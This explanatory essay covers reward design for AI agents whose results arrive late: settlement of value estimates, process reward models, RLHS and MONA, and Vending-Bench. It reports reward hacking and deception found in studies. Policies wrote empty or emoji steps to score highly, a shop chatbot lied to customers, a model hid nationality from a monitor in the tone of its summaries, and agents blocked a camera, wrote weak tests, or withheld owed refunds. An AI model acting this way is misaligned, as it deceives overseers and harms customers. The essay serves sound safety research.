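### What settlement adds

Ng and colleagues' theorem applies to bonuses added to a real reward, but the company has no real reward on day 30. If it rewards the agent only for changes in the value estimate, the agent's total reward is V_T − V₀. The estimates in between cancel out, but the last one still counts in full, so the agent gains from raising it by any of the methods in the previous section.

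Suppose the launch starts at V₀ = 0.30. With vouchers and enthusiastic copy, the agent brings the estimate to V_T = 0.90 by day 30, although launches like this one make a profit only 25% of the time. The agent's pay is 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60. At month twelve the company learns Y and can add one more payment, Y − V_T:

(V_T − V₀) + (Y − V_T) = Y − V₀

The last reward averages 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65, which brings the average total to −0.05 because the inflated estimate cancels out. A single launch gives a total of either 1 − 0.30 = +0.70 or 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, so the agent can still gain by luck, but it can't expect to gain from the inflation. An agent that raises the real chance of profit from 0.30 to 0.40 and leaves the model with an accurate estimate would average 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10.

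| Agent | Last estimate | True chance of profit | Pay before settlement | Average pay after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates the estimate | 0.90 | 0.25 | +0.60 | −0.05 |
| Improves the launch | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Without settlement, training would favor the first agent by a wide margin. With it, the order reverses.

This is the same condition as the zero potential for final states. When the launch ends, its potential falls from V_T to zero. This subtracts V_T from the agent's reward, and the company adds the real reward Y. The textbook chapter derives the identity from the other direction, showing that the temporal-difference errors add up to the actual return minus the first estimate if the estimates stay fixed during an episode.

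Settlement works only if the agent can't influence V₀. An agent that writes the launch plan could lower V₀ by describing the market as hopeless, then earn credit for an ordinary result. The company can avoid this by fixing V₀ before the agent does anything, or by comparing only launches that start from the same state.

The correction also has to cancel the earlier credit after discounting. If training discounts rewards by 1% a day, a deduction made 335 days after day 30 counts for only about 3% of its nominal amount, so an agent could keep almost all the credit from an inflated estimate. The discounted formula prevents this by making a small deduction every day in between. While the estimate stays at 0.90, the daily reward is 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.009. After discounting, these daily deductions and the final one exactly cancel the earlier credit. A company that gives no rewards between day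 30 and month twelve has to make the final deduction larger to offset the discounting.

### Process reward models

For text-based work, value estimates usually come from a process reward model, which scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two things such a score can mean. Some models learn whether a step is correct, and can be trained on data such as PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked each step. Others learn the step's value, meaning the chance that the solution will end in a right answer from there. The two can differ because a correct step may not bring the solution any closer to the answer.

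To get value labels, researchers cut a solution off partway and have a language model finish it several times. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the partial solution gets a label of 0.75. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cruder version that marks a step as good if any of eight completions succeeds. The process reward model then learns to predict the labels, usually with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. After training, it can estimate the value of a new partial solution without any completions.

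The method requires restarting the work from the middle and checking the result. A computer can finish a math problem eight times in seconds, but the company can't rerun the bicycle market from day 30. It has only one outcome for each past launch, and a different agent may have produced it.

Several recent methods extend step scores to agents that use tools, and most of them measure progress as a change. AgentPRM, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey, was trained on attempts in a simulated web shop and two text-based worlds. It predicts the expected success after an action and the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's typical action in that state. *PGPO* (2026) uses no separate scoring model. It estimates a state's potential from the results of a group of attempts that share that state, then credits each action with the change in potential.

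*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a step score from two versions of the agent's model, one before and one after reinforcement learning. Roughly, an action scores well if training made it more likely. The score outperformed ready-made reward models at choosing among attempts, judging uncertainty and locating the step where an attempt failed, but none of these uses involves training against the score. The score also favors whatever the earlier training rewarded, including cheerful reports if that training favored them.

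Rewarding changes in the value estimate can leave most steps with no reward. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) describes this problem in mathematical reasoning, where success often depends on several steps together, so the estimated accuracy stays flat across most of them. The paper's method looks a limited number of steps ahead for a significant change and credits the earlier step with a reduced share of it. This gives the model more to learn from, but the rewards no longer telescope exactly.

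*ToolPRMBench* (2026) tested process reward models on tool use and found that larger and more capable models judged steps better, but that size and general ability weren't enough without specialized training.

### When the score is the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a policy on such a score alone. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. They did one run with each of two process reward models and tracked the policy's real accuracy without including it in the reward. They summarize the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs failed in different ways.

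Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success at each step, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution. That reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. This setup is very close to the unsettled scheme. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, which all have the same initial estimate V₀, so using the final estimate V_T as the reward has the same effect as using V_T − V₀. The final estimate ended up more than 0.75 above the real success rate, and no later adjustment to the reward corrected for the difference.

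Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is built to detect the first mistake, so its lowest score for any step in a solution served as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistake to detect.

To test how much of the Skywork reward depended on style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because the policy solved so few problems in training. They ran this test only for the Skywork model.

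Tests without training gave little warning of what happened in training. When the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, a larger Skywork model's scores changed by only 0.02 on average, which suggested that style hardly mattered. They also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the Qwen model's. The Qwen model therefore seemed more robust until a policy trained against it found an opening sentence that earned full marks. A company that checks its value model only on past launches could be misled in the same way.

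The experiment used small models on one kind of mathematics, and most of the problems were too hard for the policy, so exploiting the scorer was an easier way to raise its reward than solving them. A stronger policy might have improved at the problems first, and a stronger scorer might have detected empty solutions. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such weaknesses without anyone trying to cheat, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current agents.

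### Where process rewards have helped

Gao and colleagues also saw a policy exploit a process reward model, and then found ways to prevent it. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, combining a process score with a success reward for right answers. When they used the process score directly as the reward for each step, the policy added steps that did nothing, and eventually wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. The process scores for one such solution totaled 146. After the first pass through the training data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had already fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training with the success reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

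One of the two fixes, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. This reverses the order of subtraction in the bonus from Ng and colleagues' theorem, but it also telescopes, so the process rewards for a whole solution add up to the first step's score and extra steps add no reward. The other, Clip, penalizes only steps that score below a threshold. Accuracy was 30.7% with Delta, 30.3% with Clip and 31.4% with both. The fixes removed nearly all the harm, but the best version beat the plain success reward by less than one percentage point. When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely next token, the gain was slightly larger, from 27.1% to 28.2%.

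Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a larger benefit in *Stop Summation*. They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems and compared two ways of combining step scores. When the reward was the sum of the scores, training collapsed by step 25 because the model learned to write high-scoring steps about how to approach a problem and never solved it. When only the worst step counted, training on step scores alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy across five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. Training on verified answers alone reached 48.3%, and runs that used step scores matched its accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many training steps.

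But the policy trained on process scores alone also began to exploit them, around training step 270. It replaced solutions with irrelevant remarks such as "Happy Birthday" or with nothing, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, which had to be chosen using real test results. Counting only the worst step in a solution delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run also counted only the worst step, and it failed within 100 training steps.

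Cheng and colleagues got their best results by mixing in some real outcomes. They used process scores throughout and added verified answers for a random tenth of the problems, about 800. The average rose to 53.3%, and training remained stable. Most of that gain comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, against 60% for either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture beat verified answers by less than one point on average. It also scored highest with the other two base models, beating verified answers by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the rise to 53.3% suggests.

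When the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores in the mixture, training collapsed at step 365 of a run on Qwen2.5-7B. The policy had started to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. Five updates were enough to ruin the policy. The process reward model's training data contained no such repetition, and the model did not penalize it.

The main difference from Tiwari and colleagues' work is that Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both included real outcomes in the reward. Gao's team checked every answer and gave success five times the weight of a process score, while Cheng's team checked a tenth of the problems. Limiting the total reward for a long solution also mattered, since both teams saw training fail when scores could accumulate. The policy's starting ability probably helped too. Cheng's main model could already solve about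 40% of its test problems, so it could realistically increase its reward by getting better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that process reward models are often better for selecting among finished attempts, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where policies may exploit them severely.

The checked tenth is the hard part to copy for the lamp. Cheng and colleagues had those 800 answers before training began and could check a new attempt against them within seconds. The company's only checked launches are at least a year old. The company can use their results to correct the value model, but not to determine whether the vouchers today's agent is sending out will lead to a profit.

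## Judged progress and the rater's foresight

A value model needs records of many finished launches. A company without them can ask a rater, a person or a language model with instructions, to read what the agent has done and judge how well the launch is going. The rater may give a score, such as 8 out of 10, or choose the better of two attempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat assistants, uses such choices. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

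Some ratings concern only the past, such as whether the lamp agent answered every customer within a day, which a rater can check in the log. But a rating of unfinished work usually depends on what will happen next. Suppose that by day 30 the agent has spent $3,000 on a stand at a bicycle fair in month four. A rater who approves of this expects the fair to bring in more than it cost. The 8 out of 10 includes that forecast without stating it, so nobody can check it against the accounts later, as they could with the analyst's $40,000 forecast. The company could make these forecasts checkable by asking raters to write down a profit figure next to each rating, but the agent could still influence the forecasts before the real results arrive.

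### Rating after a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace a failure of RLHF to this hidden forecast. They consider a chatbot that advises shoppers. The value of its advice depends on what the shopper buys, but the shopper rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. If the chatbot falsely claims that a cheap television has the 8K resolution the shopper needs, it gets a high rating, and the shopper learns the truth only after paying.

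Let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation and s the state of the world, here the television's real resolution. EU(s, z) is the utility the shopper can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. The paper compares two ways of averaging over what s might be:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s follows the shopper's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s follows a simulator's beliefs P(s | w)

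Here w is the information the simulator has. In both formulas, z affects the utility by determining what the shopper buys. In the foresight value, z also determines what the shopper believes about the television, so the chatbot can raise the value by misleading the shopper. It can't raise the hindsight value that way, as long as w doesn't include the conversation.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the shopper's decision and its result, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating.

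The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a shopper gains 1 from a television with 8K resolution, loses 1 from a television without it, and gets 0 from buying nothing. No television in the shop has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper leaves and the chatbot earns 0. The value of a lie depends on who judges it:

| Source of the belief about the television | Chance it assigns to 8K | Value of the lie |
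|---|---|---|
| A shopper who trusts the chatbot | 95% | +0.90 |
| A simulator that hasn't seen the conversation | 20% | −0.60 |
| A simulator that has read the conversation and believes it | 90% | +0.80 |
| A worse simulator that hasn't seen the conversation | 60% | +0.20 |

If the simulator is wrong 20% of the time, the lie still has a negative expected reward: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.60. But if the simulator reads the conversation and treats the chatbot's claims as true, lying is rewarded again. The simulator also has to be accurate enough, because one that is wrong 60% of the time rewards the lie on average, even though the chatbot has no influence over it.

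The simulated outcome also has to extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With a discount of 1% a day, a rater who sees only the first thirty simulated days of the lamp launch misses about 73% of the total weight on future rewards, and so still has to guess most of the result. Extending the simulation to a year reduces the missing share to 2.5%.

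### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbots were two small, older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. In each conversation the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them.

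The researchers measured true utility separately from the ratings. Utility was −1 if the customer bought an item without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable item, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

In the shopping test, reinforcement learning on immediate ratings gave Llama-2-7B an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. When the rater saw a simulated outcome first, the average rating was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. True utility was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator, which supports the claim that a weaker simulator can help. In the restaurant and course tests, training on immediate ratings also made customers happier but worse off, while training on simulated outcomes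 made them better off.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with RLHS. Each person had a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate is based on that choice.

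| Measure | Ordinary feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference and slightly preferred the one that harmed its customers. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the other. Apparently, people could judge honest advice immediately but couldn't tell when advice was false.

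The outcomes in these experiments were unusually simple, because the simulator only had to work out whether an item had a certain feature. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. They also describe a failure that remained after training. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The RLHS chatbot mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and got the racks, so the rater had no reason to complain about the simulated outcome. In the shopping tests, the gap between ratings and utility was smaller when raters also saw the facts about the options the customer hadn't bought.

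The lamp launch also makes it harder to keep the simulator independent of the agent. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution by talking about it, so the simulator can ignore the conversation without becoming less accurate. But the lamp agent sets the price and writes the shop page, and both affect how well the launch goes. The simulator therefore has to account for the agent's actions while ignoring its claims, which is difficult because the shop page is both an action and a set of claims.

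### Approving an action without seeing its result

*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), recommends nearly the opposite of RLHS. An overseer forecasts how useful each action will be, and training uses that forecast as a reward while withholding the action's later results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" because only the overseer looks ahead.

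The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy whose steps wouldn't be rewarded separately. Suppose that on day 3 the lamp agent changes the shop's software so that an order sent in two parcels counts as two orders. On day 25, it starts shipping each lamp and its bracket separately. Repeat orders appear to double, and so does the projection. Changing the software brought no reward on day 3, and splitting the orders would have brought none without that change.

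Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a in state s_t that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow:

r(s_t, a) + E[γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …]

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

r_I(s_t, a) + r_A(s_t, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. With ordinary training, the reward on day 25 makes the software change on day 3 more likely next time. With MONA, the software change is rewarded only according to the overseer's judgment of it on day 3. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step seems worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

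Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram of which variables affect which. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof covers only incentives, so a policy could still stumble on a harmful plan or have learned one elsewhere. A MONA agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

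### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the programming test, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct test cases, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy test cases and then weak code that passed them. This earned a high measured reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting less natural.

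In the loan test, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances as a cause for concern. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

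The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes two boxes into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole, and the task ends when a camera detects the first box going in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the project's released data that an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did. The MONA agent did the job as intended 99.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary agent.

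Farquhar and colleagues used the same grid to test what happens when the overseer's forecasts are poor. They added random errors to the approval and let the agent plan several steps ahead instead of one. Planning further ahead made up for the errors, but agents that planned too far ahead went back to blocking the camera.

### What approval costs

An agent trained with MONA gets no credit for a good idea that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players thought it was a blunder until the game showed it was brilliant. The lamp agent might discover that the lamp sells better as a gift at twice the price. If the overseer considers that absurd, training will discourage it, regardless of later profits.

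MONA can still produce an agent better than its overseer. If the approval equals the result an expert would get by taking over after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action with the highest approval at each step, while the expert sometimes picks a worse one. If the approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, the agent becomes optimal. Both results assume perfect training and accurate approval.

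Heath tried a more realistic source of approval in Camera Dropbox. One model learned to predict the chance of intended behavior and another the chance of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned approval in general, because that agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath also attributes the result to too little training.

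Showing the overseer what happens next, the obvious way to improve the approval, can undo MONA's protection. In a variation of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the accuracy of that decision as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. Data for process reward models is often labeled by finishing a piece of work several times and counting the successes, which has the same weakness. A more powerful forecaster can also cause the problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve of the trick without knowing about it.

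In 2025 the researchers proposed MONA for stronger systems whose strategies people might not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking.

### Why both papers can be right

RLHS and MONA address different ways of exploiting a rater. In the shopping experiments, one false sentence was enough to earn a good rating. MONA wouldn't have prevented this, since the overseer might have believed the sentence too. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear. In the loan test, the problem was the measured outcome. Nationality predicted the right answer in that data, so a rater who saw the outcome would have learned that the model's decisions were correct and rated its summaries more highly.

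The choice therefore depends on whether the company has more reason to distrust its raters' beliefs or its measure of success. Twelve-month profit is hard to fake when it is taken from bank records, but an agent could earn it by hiding a battery fault until the warranty runs out. A rater who sees the profit may approve of everything that led to it, while one who sees only that the agent deleted a safety warning on day 20 is more likely to object.

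Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems, it is safer to reward foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks, which they expect to be easier to detect. The shoppers in the RLHS study missed such a hack, but they couldn't see the table of features, which would have let them catch the false claim immediately. The company could therefore give its overseer as many facts as possible about the present, such as bank statements and product tests, while keeping later results out of the reward. This would make the overseer harder to deceive without rewarding the agent for schemes that succeed later. Neither paper tests this combination.

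### How early ratings of research ideas held up

Neither method shows how well expert judgments predict results when nobody is training an agent to exploit them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this with research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models without knowing which came from researchers and which came from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

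| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure before the work and lower on every measure afterward. The later differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more. The raters' forecasts of effectiveness were right on average for the human ideas but too high for the AI's, and overestimating only one source can reverse a ranking.

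The early scores also did poorly at predicting how effective individual ideas would be. The correlation between predicted and later effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. These estimates are rough. With 24 AI ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.54. Early ratings may still have some value, but the study gives little reason to rely on them.

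The raters' comments help explain the drop. With no results to look at, many assumed the idea would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Raters of the finished projects could see whether the method beat simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that raters of the ideas had rarely mentioned. Changes made during the work explain only a little of the drop. For six of the AI's ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic grading, but leaving those six out didn't alter the conclusions. Both groups of projects also stayed about equally faithful to the original ideas.

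Selection may be another part of the explanation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The AI ideas that reached the raters had therefore been chosen from a large pool for how good they looked, and ideas chosen this way tend to turn out worse than they looked. Si and colleagues' experiment can't separate this effect from others, such as AI proposals sounding more impressive than they are.

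The "after" scores are also expert opinions, though they are based on real experiments, and nobody yet knows how much influence the projects will have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. Its findings about human raters are less likely to be out of date.

### Rating the process instead of the prospects

A rater could also try to avoid forecasting and judge only whether the agent is working well. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained an agent this way. The agent searches the web to estimate the probability of a future event. It works in segments, and at the end of most of them it writes notes on the evidence, its current probabilities and what to look up next. It then discards the raw search results and continues from the notes.

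Another model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria covering the agent's searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth up to 2 points each, so a segment can earn up to 30 points. The reward is the score divided by 30, so 24 points gives 0.8, but a serious violation, such as an invented fact, sets the reward to −1 regardless of the score. The judge has no access to the outcome, and its instructions forbid it from making its own forecast. The method relies on the assumption that good research habits lead to good forecasts, rather than on the judge's forecast of the event.

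Chai and colleagues don't use outcomes as the reward because they can take weeks or months to arrive and are noisy, since a lucky guess can be right when a well-supported forecast is wrong. To illustrate the noise, they examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without. The researchers conclude that outcomes don't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result could mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much for accuracy, which would be a problem for the rubric. Thirty questions are too few to decide between these explanations.

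They also prove that an ideal rubric would make training more efficient. Its score for a segment would equal the change in value (the expected final reward) over that segment, V_(k+1) − V_k. Scoring each segment this way leaves the average training update unchanged and removes the noise from later events. An imperfect rubric can still help if its errors are small compared with the noise it removes. But the actual rubric scores quality on a fixed scale, and the proof doesn't show that these scores are close to the ideal ones.

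To get results quickly, the researchers built a test called Polymarket-Sim. Every day it takes 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that are due to resolve the next day, so a full evaluation takes two to three days. The published results cover 126 questions from late August and early September 2026. The researchers also used 229 questions from ForecastBench, an existing forecasting benchmark. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. PPO, like GRPO, is a training algorithm.

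| Version of the agent | Polymarket-Sim | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen3.6-35B) | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With note-taking | 0.193 | not tested |
| With note-taking and vetted examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| The same, plus rubric training (PPO) | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| The same, plus rubric training (GRPO) | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Market price at the deadline | 0.134 | not reported |

The best version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.205 and 0.184, but did not beat the market. Rubric training with PPO produced 0.041 of the total improvement of 0.047 on ForecastBench, but only 0.015 of 0.074 on Polymarket-Sim, where a difference of 0.015 could be chance because there were only 126 questions. Without the note-taking system, rubric training with PPO worsened the original model's Brier score on Polymarket-Sim from 0.221 to about 0.238, while GRPO improved it to about 0.162.

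The experiments compare rubric training with no further training, not with training on real outcomes, so they don't show that the rubric is the better reward. Turtel and colleagues improved a forecasting model by training it on outcomes alone, though on different questions.

A rater who took the agent's growing confidence as a sign of progress would have been misled. As the GRPO version worked through the ForecastBench questions, its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.176 to 0.183.

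For the lamp, a rubric could reward the agent for testing prices on small groups of customers, checking suppliers' claims and recording complaints. The company could score all of this on day 30. It would still need profit data to find out whether launches with high scores earn more money.

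## Simulated outcomes

A company without profit data can generate some with a *simulator*, a program that stores an artificial market, including the lamp's price, the stock, the orders and the bank balance, and updates it one day at a time. Each day the agent acts, perhaps by changing the price or emailing a supplier. The program then calculates how many customers buy, deducts the bills and moves to the next day. Because there are no real customers to wait for, a simulated year takes only as long as the agent needs to make its decisions.

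The program can simulate customers and suppliers with explicit rules or with a language model. For example, a rule might raise sales from 10 lamps a day to 13 when the price falls from $40 to $35. A language model playing a supplier reads the agent's email and writes a reply, so it can respond to offers that no rule covers.

The final profit is a realized outcome inside the simulation, because nobody had to estimate it. For the real lamp it is a projection, and the projection gap depends on how the artificial market differs from the real one. Small differences can become large over a year. If simulated sales grow 1% more each week than real sales would, after 52 weeks they are 1.01^52 ≈ 1.68 times as high as real sales would be. The ranking of agents stays the same if every agent gets the same boost. It can change if the error depends on what an agent does, for instance because simulated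 customers keep responding to discount emails no matter how many they receive.

### Counting stock or counting cash

The best-known business simulation for agents is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, which also made Make Me a Million-Bench. The first version, from 2025, scored an agent's net worth, which included unsold stock at an assumed value. *Vending-Bench 2* scores only the bank balance after a simulated year, and the agent's instructions include the line "Unrealized potential profits do not count towards your balance." The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee.

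The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each start a simulated lamp launch with $10,000, and customers will buy exactly 200 lamps at $40 each. The first agent orders 200 lamps at the usual price of $20 each. The second orders 500 to get a bulk price of $15 each. The simulator values unsold lamps at $20 each. The first agent ranks higher on final cash, with $14,000 to the second's $10,500, but the second ranks higher when unsold lamps are included, with $16,500 to the first's $14,000.

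| | Orders 200 lamps | Orders 500 lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cash | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Paid for stock | −$4,000 | −$7,500 |
| Received for 200 lamps | +$8,000 | +$8,000 |
| Final bank balance | $14,000 | $10,500 |
| Assumed value of unsold lamps | $0 | $6,000 |
| Net worth | $14,000 | $16,500 |

By net worth, the second agent finishes $2,500 ahead. If the other 300 lamps never sell, it finishes $3,500 behind. The assumed value of $20 per lamp builds a small projection into the score, and an agent can raise its score by accumulating unsold stock. Scoring by bank balance removes that projection by valuing leftover stock at zero, which undervalues the lamps if they would sell the following spring.

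A bank balance also leaves out debts. In the last week, 50 customers of the first agent report a faulty switch and ask for their $40 back. If the agent pays, it finishes with $12,000. If it ignores them, it finishes with $14,000, because the simulation stops before the refusal has any consequences. In a real launch, the customers could go to their card companies, which might take back the $2,000 and charge $15 per case, leaving the agent with $11,250. Ignoring the customers is therefore the worse decision, but it scores $2,000 higher. This is the same timing problem as before, except that the agent knows exactly when the scoring ends.

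The company could subtract unpaid refunds and bills from the final balance. It could also run the simulation for another 90 days without letting the agent act, so that late claims and returns arrive before scoring. Both remedies work only if the simulator generates the claims.

### What agents did in Vending-Bench

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in Vending-Bench 2, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Opus 5 ($11,182), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and Opus 5.5 ($9,235). Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth when Andon Labs tested it in November. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any of these models did.

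A simulated year costs about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, ten thousand simulated years would cost about $1 million, compared with $4.5 million for ten thousand three-day trials like the one Bottleneck Labs ran with real money.

Version 2 includes dissatisfied customers who can email at any time to demand refunds, and several models avoided paying them. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 offered a customer $3.50 and then decided against paying. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports refunds in the arena version, where several agents run machines at the same location. Over six games, Opus 5 refunded $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

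If Opus 5 was right about that, changing the end date wouldn't remove the incentive to ignore refunds. An agent would gain as much by ignoring them in the first month as in the last, because the simulator leaves out what a real business would lose in reputation and disputed payments. Withholding refunds probably did little to decide who won, since GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds come to about $109 a game and agents in later arena games finished with averages of roughly $8,000 to $10,500. But training can reinforce a behavior that brings even a small, dependable gain.

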